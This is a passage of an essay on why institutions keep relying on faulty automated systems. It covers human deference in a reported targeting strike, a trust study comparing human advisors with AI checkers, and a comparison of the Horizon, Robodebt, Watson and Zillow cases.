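Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Deference could have contributed even if both companies' statements are true. If an old database lists a school as a military building, software can process the entry as designed and an officer can approve the target without looking further. Amodei's remark about the final decision concerns who has the authority to make it, not how closely that person checked. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that pace doesn't rule out careful review, because many officers may have worked in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets months earlier.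 The Pentagon would have to answer for the result, and it also holds the evidence that could settle the question, much as the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's bugs.

### Who gets the blame

An institution will find it easier to keep a system if people blame someone else for its errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, describes someone who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Postmasters were in this position for years.

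*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* studied how people divide their trust between a human advisor and an AI assistant. Its 157 participants played students planning their courses with an academic advisor. In three of the six groups, the advisor missed that a course was not allowed. Depending on the group, the advisor caught the mistake later in a rule book, asked an AI to check, or had an AI that checked everything automatically. Every participant ended up with a correct timetable and then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to use the advisor again.

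| Who checked the advisor's work | Average rating if the advisor made no mistake | Average rating if the advisor missed one |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor, with no AI | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| An AI, when the advisor asked it to | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| An AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The advisor lost a good deal of trust over the mistake, even though it did no harm. The AI assistant gained no significant trust for catching it. The loss looks smaller with automatic checking, but each group had only 22 to 29 people, so the differences between the three rows could be due to chance.

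The AI in this experiment was never wrong, so the study can't show whom people would blame for an AI's error. It also measured trust and did not directly measure whom people held responsible. If people do focus on whoever they deal with in person, a claimant wrongly refused by the benefits office may be angry with the caseworker. The office could then discipline or retrain the caseworker and leave the AI system unchanged.

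### What predicts continued reliance

Organisations seem most likely to keep relying on a faulty system if other people bear the harm from its errors, if those people can't get their reports to anyone able to act, and if there is nothing to replace it. Four cases, all chosen because they are well known, can suggest this but can't prove it.

| | Who paid for most errors | Who could show that it had erred | What could replace it | What happened after clear warnings |
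|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Postmasters | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Nothing that was ready | Prosecutions for over a decade; software still in use |
| Robodebt | Benefit recipients | Recipients with old payslips | Slower checks by staff | About three more years of use |
| Watson at the Danish hospital | The hospital, and patients if doctors had followed it | Its own doctors | The doctors' judgement | Dropped after a trial |
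| Zillow's house buying | Zillow | Zillow, at each sale | Its older business of property listings | Closed within months |

Whether an institution keeps an advisor that has erred probably depends most on who pays for the errors. Robodebt had a workable alternative, since staff had previously checked people's earnings individually, and the government constantly heard about the errors. It kept the scheme anyway because the errors brought in money. For the same reason, an AI system that wrongly refuses benefits is likely to last longer than one that wrongly grants them, even if the two err equally often.

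To report errors effectively, people need both a complaints form and a way to learn of each other's cases. Robodebt's victims won their cases one at a time without learning of the others. If the benefits office published every successful appeal against its AI system, claimants could cite earlier cases and journalists could count them.

Organisations tend to lose their alternatives to a system after they adopt it. A hospital that keeps its cancer doctors can drop an AI advisor quickly, but a benefits office that has dismissed its assessors would need months to recruit and train new ones, and would have to keep paying claims in the meantime. If the developer withdraws the model, an office without assessors also has to accept whichever version replaces it. Keeping a few assessors to decide a random sample of claims by hand would cost money every year, but it would let the office measure how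 often the AI system and its own staff disagree, and retain people who could train others if it dropped the system.
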